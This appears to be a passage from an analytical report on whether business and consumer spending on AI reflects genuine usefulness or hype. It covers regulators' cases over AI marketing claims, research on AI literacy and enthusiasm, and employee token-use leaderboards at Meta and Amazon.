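According to Subscription Insider's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Price Changes*, the Australian court had not ruled by the summer of 2026, and Italy's competition authority had opened its own investigation in June. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened one on 27 July. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in Britain a Personal plan with Copilot costs £84.99 a year and the Classic version £59.99. The CMA's case page, *Microsoft*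 (2026), states that the authority has made no finding and will provide an update by the end of the year.

All three cases concern what Microsoft told its customers, so Copilot could still be worth the extra £25 to many of them. But if the Australian allegations are true, renewals of these plans aren't evidence that people wanted AI. The Australian case covers only home plans. Businesses in the trials described earlier had to choose to buy Copilot as a separate $30 licence.

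### Are people who know less about AI keener on it?

If hype drives adoption, people who understand AI poorly might be the most eager to use it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found this pattern in a comparison of 27 countries and in all six further studies of students and online participants.

In one study, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and read a sample of ChatGPT's writing. They then rated how much they would use such a tool for four assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its work unchanged). Students who got ten more answers right gave ratings about half a point lower on average. The comparison of countries used opinion polls from 2021. In countries with double the AI skills score, the share of people who viewed AI favourably was six percentage points lower on average.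 Adjusting for income, education and life expectancy reduced the difference to under four points.

The researchers explain this by saying that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. They may be awed that a program can judge whether a joke is funny, while someone who knows about pattern matching is less impressed. The link reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities such as humour or emotion, where people who knew more about AI were keener to use it.

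In a study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI were interested in it even though they thought it less capable and feared it more. Their interest therefore doesn't show that they believed exaggerated claims. When the researchers asked 36 senior executives at a European insurer which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more about AI. Tully and colleagues suggest that companies instead target customers who know less and emphasise the magic of AI.

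The link is also fairly weak. Published statistics from four of the studies imply that knowledge of AI accounts for between 0.5% and 10% of the differences in people's enthusiasm. Most of the studies asked people what they would like to use, and only one asked what they had used.

Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed that one, a survey of 401 people about five kinds of AI tool. The original authors had averaged the five together. Separating them, Inouzhe Valdes estimated the share of people who had not used each kind in the past six months:

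| Knowledge of AI | Never used a writing assistant such as ChatGPT | Never used a given other tool, such as an image generator or health app |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 27% | 50% |
| Very high | 35% | 82% |

The difference for writing assistants could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant when Inouzhe Valdes adjusted instead for the original study's set of personal characteristics, so it may be real but small. People who know little about AI are more likely to have tried a meditation app with an AI label, but only slightly more likely, if at all, to use a chatbot.

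*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), a newer survey of 200 people, found the opposite link. Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly were more willing to use AI agents with social skills. The two findings can both be right, because people who use AI a lot may feel they understand it and still do badly on a test.

Awe may therefore help to sell novelties to consumers. But it doesn't explain well why the biggest spenders, software engineers and technology firms, pay for AI, since they know more about it than almost anyone.

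### What sellers claim

Microsoft advertised that 67% to 75% of Copilot users said they were more productive, with the share rising the longer they had used it. In June 2025 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, concluded that Microsoft had measured users' impressions of their productivity. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or explain its basis.

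Staff in the British Department for Business and Trade's evaluation of the same product also reported saving time, but the evaluation found no robust evidence of higher productivity. Microsoft's percentages could be accurate and still mean little, because someone who saves a minute a week counts as "more productive" just like someone who saves five hours. The randomised trial in 66 firms found that the product saved time on email, so Microsoft's advertising made a limited benefit sound general.

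GitHub made a similar leap with its own Copilot, the coding tool, which it has long advertised as making developers 55% faster. The figure comes from the 2023 web-server experiment by Peng and colleagues, several of whom worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. Their participants took 55.8% less time, which would let a developer finish 126% more such tasks in a day. In the later trials, developers doing their normal jobs completed only 26% more tasks.

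A developer who believed the advertisement would expect too much from GitHub Copilot, but might still be right to buy it. It cost businesses $19 a month per developer at the time, so if a developer's time was worth $60 an hour, it had to save each developer about 20 minutes a month to cover its price.

### False claims and the law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has pursued a series of "AI-washing" cases against companies that allegedly lied about their AI. On 21 May 2026 it announced an action against three marketing companies over an AI tool called "Active Listening". DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts this as the thirteenth such case since 2024. Seven of the latest eight involved claims made to other businesses, so business buyers are also at risk of being misled.

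Workado claimed that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate, but the FTC said independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general text, barely better than chance. The FTC also settled with Evolv and IntelliVision over allegedly deceptive claims about Evolv's AI security scanners and IntelliVision's facial recognition software.

In August 2025 the FTC (2025) sued Air AI, accusing it of making false claims about its services' performance, the profits buyers could expect and its refund guarantees. The settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but the operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford more, CFO Dive reports. That payment does little for the small businesses that lost money, and it may not deter other sellers.

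Lawyers disagree about how strict the FTC still is. An article on Mondaq argues that the agency has largely stopped acting against AI companies over what their products can do. It cites the agency's rare decision to cancel its own order against Rytr, a writing assistant that could produce detailed fake reviews. But the Rytr complaint was about what customers might do with a tool that worked. The Active Listening case suggests that the agency will still act when it thinks a seller has lied about a product.

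None of the companies in these cases makes frontier models. Thirteen cases in more than two years also can't show how common false claims are, since regulators pursue only a few of the sellers who make them. Still, the cases give buyers good reason to ask for a trial before signing a long contract, especially with a little-known company that promises profits.

### Investors and rivals

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what American companies tell investors, has brought its own AI-washing cases. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over AI claims that the SEC called false. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors by saying its drive-through ordering system removed the need for human order-takers, when people were still handling most orders.

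In April 2025 the SEC charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the SEC, contract workers were completing them by hand.

These cases show that investors will pay for a company's association with AI. They can't show how many firms buy AI tools to impress investors, because a company that buys a thousand ChatGPT licences and boasts about it has broken no law. Private lawsuits haven't shown this so far either. Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy* describes an August 2026 shareholder suit alleging that Microsoft's leaders talked up its AI products while the company fell behind other developers, but no court has tested that allegation yet.

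Job cuts can also make a company's AI programme look more successful than it is. Anuj Kapur, chief executive of the software company CloudBees, told Axios that companies which attribute layoffs to AI may just be cutting staff to offset their AI bills.

Evidence that firms copy one another is a little better. In a 2025 IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. IBM sells AI services, and the question was not only about AI, but executives have little reason to admit to this if it isn't true. When researchers ask firms why they adopted AI, as Baslandze and colleagues did in 2026, executives tend to give more respectable business reasons, such as better products or lower costs.

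Copying can spread a useless tool even when every firm tests it. Suppose each firm's pilot is right 70% of the time, and firms can see what others bought but not how their pilots went. The first two firms follow their own results. If the tool is useless, there is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that both pilots wrongly suggest it works and both firms buy it. A third firm whose pilot went badly then has one bad result of its own but infers two good ones from its rivals' purchases, so it buys too. Every later firm reasons the same way. If the first two firms make opposite choices, their decisions cancel out and the next two firms are in the same position as the first two. The overall chance that the whole industry ends up buying the useless tool is about 16%.

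Economists call this an information cascade. It explains a first purchase better than a second, because a firm that has used a tool for a year no longer has to guess its value from rivals' behaviour. Large companies have had access to chatbots since 2023, and most have kept paying for AI, which is hard to explain by copying alone.

For the typical firm, though, this test is weak. The median business in Ramp's October data spent $16 per employee, little enough that a firm could keep paying just for appearances. The heaviest spenders risk much more, but many are venture-backed companies with investors to impress. Copying competitors can also be sensible, since a firm without the tool may lose business to rivals whose costs have fallen.

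### Targets and leaderboards

The clearest examples of pointless AI use come from companies that rewarded staff for using more of it, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by token use and gave the top users titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that some staff left agents running for hours to raise their totals. The contest was unofficial, but Meta's head of personnel had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026.

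OpenAI also has a leaderboard, and its top user went through 210 billion tokens in one week in March. That averages about 350,000 tokens a second, so no person could have read more than a tiny fraction of them.

Amazon went further than Meta. It wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to the Miami Herald, and a leaderboard called KiroRank tracked how many tokens they used. Amazon said token use would not affect performance reviews, but several employees told the Financial Times they thought managers were watching it. Staff ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to move up the ranking. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough.

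Gil Luria, who leads technology research at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg (2026) in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that "you get the behavior that you create the incentive for." He also noted that big technology companies invest in their own suppliers and customers. The article adds that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are heavily invested in the technology they were pressing on their staff, and that Anthropic's rising value made up nearly half of Amazon's recent profits. Managers at such companies therefore have a reason to encourage AI use that ordinary buyers don't have.

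Amazon closed its KiroRank leaderboard on 29 May 2026. Dave Treadwell, a senior executive, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". The company replaced token counts with a measure of AI-assisted code that goes into use, which is harder to inflate. Amazon said the leaderboard had served its purpose of encouraging people to try AI, but several employees suspected that the company closed it because of cheating and cost.

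Meta's leaderboard was gone by 9 April, two days after The Information's story about it became widely known. A notice on the page gave the leak of its data as the reason, and Meta said the employee had taken the leaderboard down without being asked. Later reports often misdate the closure to May and treat it as part of the same retreat. Meta also kept an official dashboard for software engineers, so the closure is poor evidence that the company had lost its enthusiasm for heavy use.

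Similar contests at several companies of Meta's size could have noticeably inflated AI sales in early 2026, even though only part of the resulting use was wasted. Claudeonomics recorded just over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. At $1.15 per million, the price businesses in Ramp's data paid in March, those tokens would cost about $69 million, or $810 per employee. If Anthropic had supplied them all, that would be about 4% of its average monthly revenue in the first quarter.

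If such contests had been a main source of demand, sales should have fallen when companies ended them. Instead, Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, and spending by Ramp's top 1% of firms was higher in October than before the summer. Luria himself doubts that the technology giants provide an outsized share of the AI companies' revenue. He says it comes from consumers and businesses "paying for access to their model." Measuring how much of Amazon's own use was for show would require its token counts from before and after 29 May.

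A target for AI use could be worth some wasted tokens if it gets staff to discover uses that they keep. Luria thinks AI tools are very powerful, but that most people won't change how they work without a push. Amazon's mistake was to measure tokens, which cost it money, instead of the work staff got done.

### Who would use it anyway?

The case for usefulness rests mainly on people who use AI voluntarily, and consumers are the simplest example. ChatGPT spread through word of mouth and news coverage after its release in November 2022. By the time OpenAI ran its first Super Bowl advertisement in February 2025, more than 300 million people were using ChatGPT every week. Free publicity may well explain why people tried it, but it explains less well why they were still using it every week two years later, when they could easily switch to a rival for free.

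So hidden choices explain some of consumers' spending on AI in software they already had, but marketing explains little of their chatbot use. AI can still be only modestly useful to consumers. The median user in the consumer-surplus survey would have given up AI for a month for $11.48.

Developers are the buyers least likely to be misled by marketing, because they can run the code to see whether it works and many pay for their own tools. The programmers who turned down METR's second trial rather than work without AI clearly want the tools. Their refusal is weaker evidence of how much the tools help, since developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed. However, that mistake came from their own experience and can be explained without advertising.

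Some developers, including some at Amazon, clearly use AI for show, but this varies by employer. When a company pays for the tools and counts tokens, a high total may be no evidence that the tools are useful. Demand is genuine when developers pay for their own subscriptions or push a reluctant employer to buy one.

The evidence is more mixed for large companies, and two studies described earlier help separate pressure from choice. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish survey found that 83% of workers had used chatbots where employers encouraged it, compared with 47% where they didn't. If encouragement caused the whole difference, it accounts for 36 of every 83 users at the encouraging firms, or about 43%. The true share is probably smaller, because employers are more likely to encourage chatbots where they suit the work. If so, at least half of those users would have used chatbots without encouragement.

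The GenAI Divide, the report behind the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail, also found that workers at more than 90% of the companies it surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. Only 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription. The sample was small, and one employee could be enough for a company to count towards the 90%. But people who use their own accounts at work, sometimes against the rules, are not doing it to please a manager. Many of the same companies had failed to get any use out of the custom tools they had paid for.

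Staff seem to have chosen better than their employers in those cases, which fits a complaint from Ali Ansari, who runs the model-training company Micro1. He told Axios that businesses buy AI as if it worked equally well everywhere, when "the reality of AI right now is that it only works for coding." This is an overstatement, since trials have measured gains in email, writing and customer support. It is closer to the truth for large AI bills, because engineering teams account for most of the spending that Ramp can trace to a department.

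Sophia Velastegui, a former chief AI officer at Microsoft, told Axios that most people automate the tasks they dislike, not the ones that matter most to the company. An employee can therefore find AI useful, and use it eagerly without any target, while the employer gets little for its money.

A large company can test how much of its AI use comes from pressure to meet usage targets. It could drop the targets in half of its teams, chosen at random, leave everyone's access unchanged and compare the two halves after three months. If the teams without targets use fewer tokens but finish as much work as the others, the tokens they stopped using were probably wasted.
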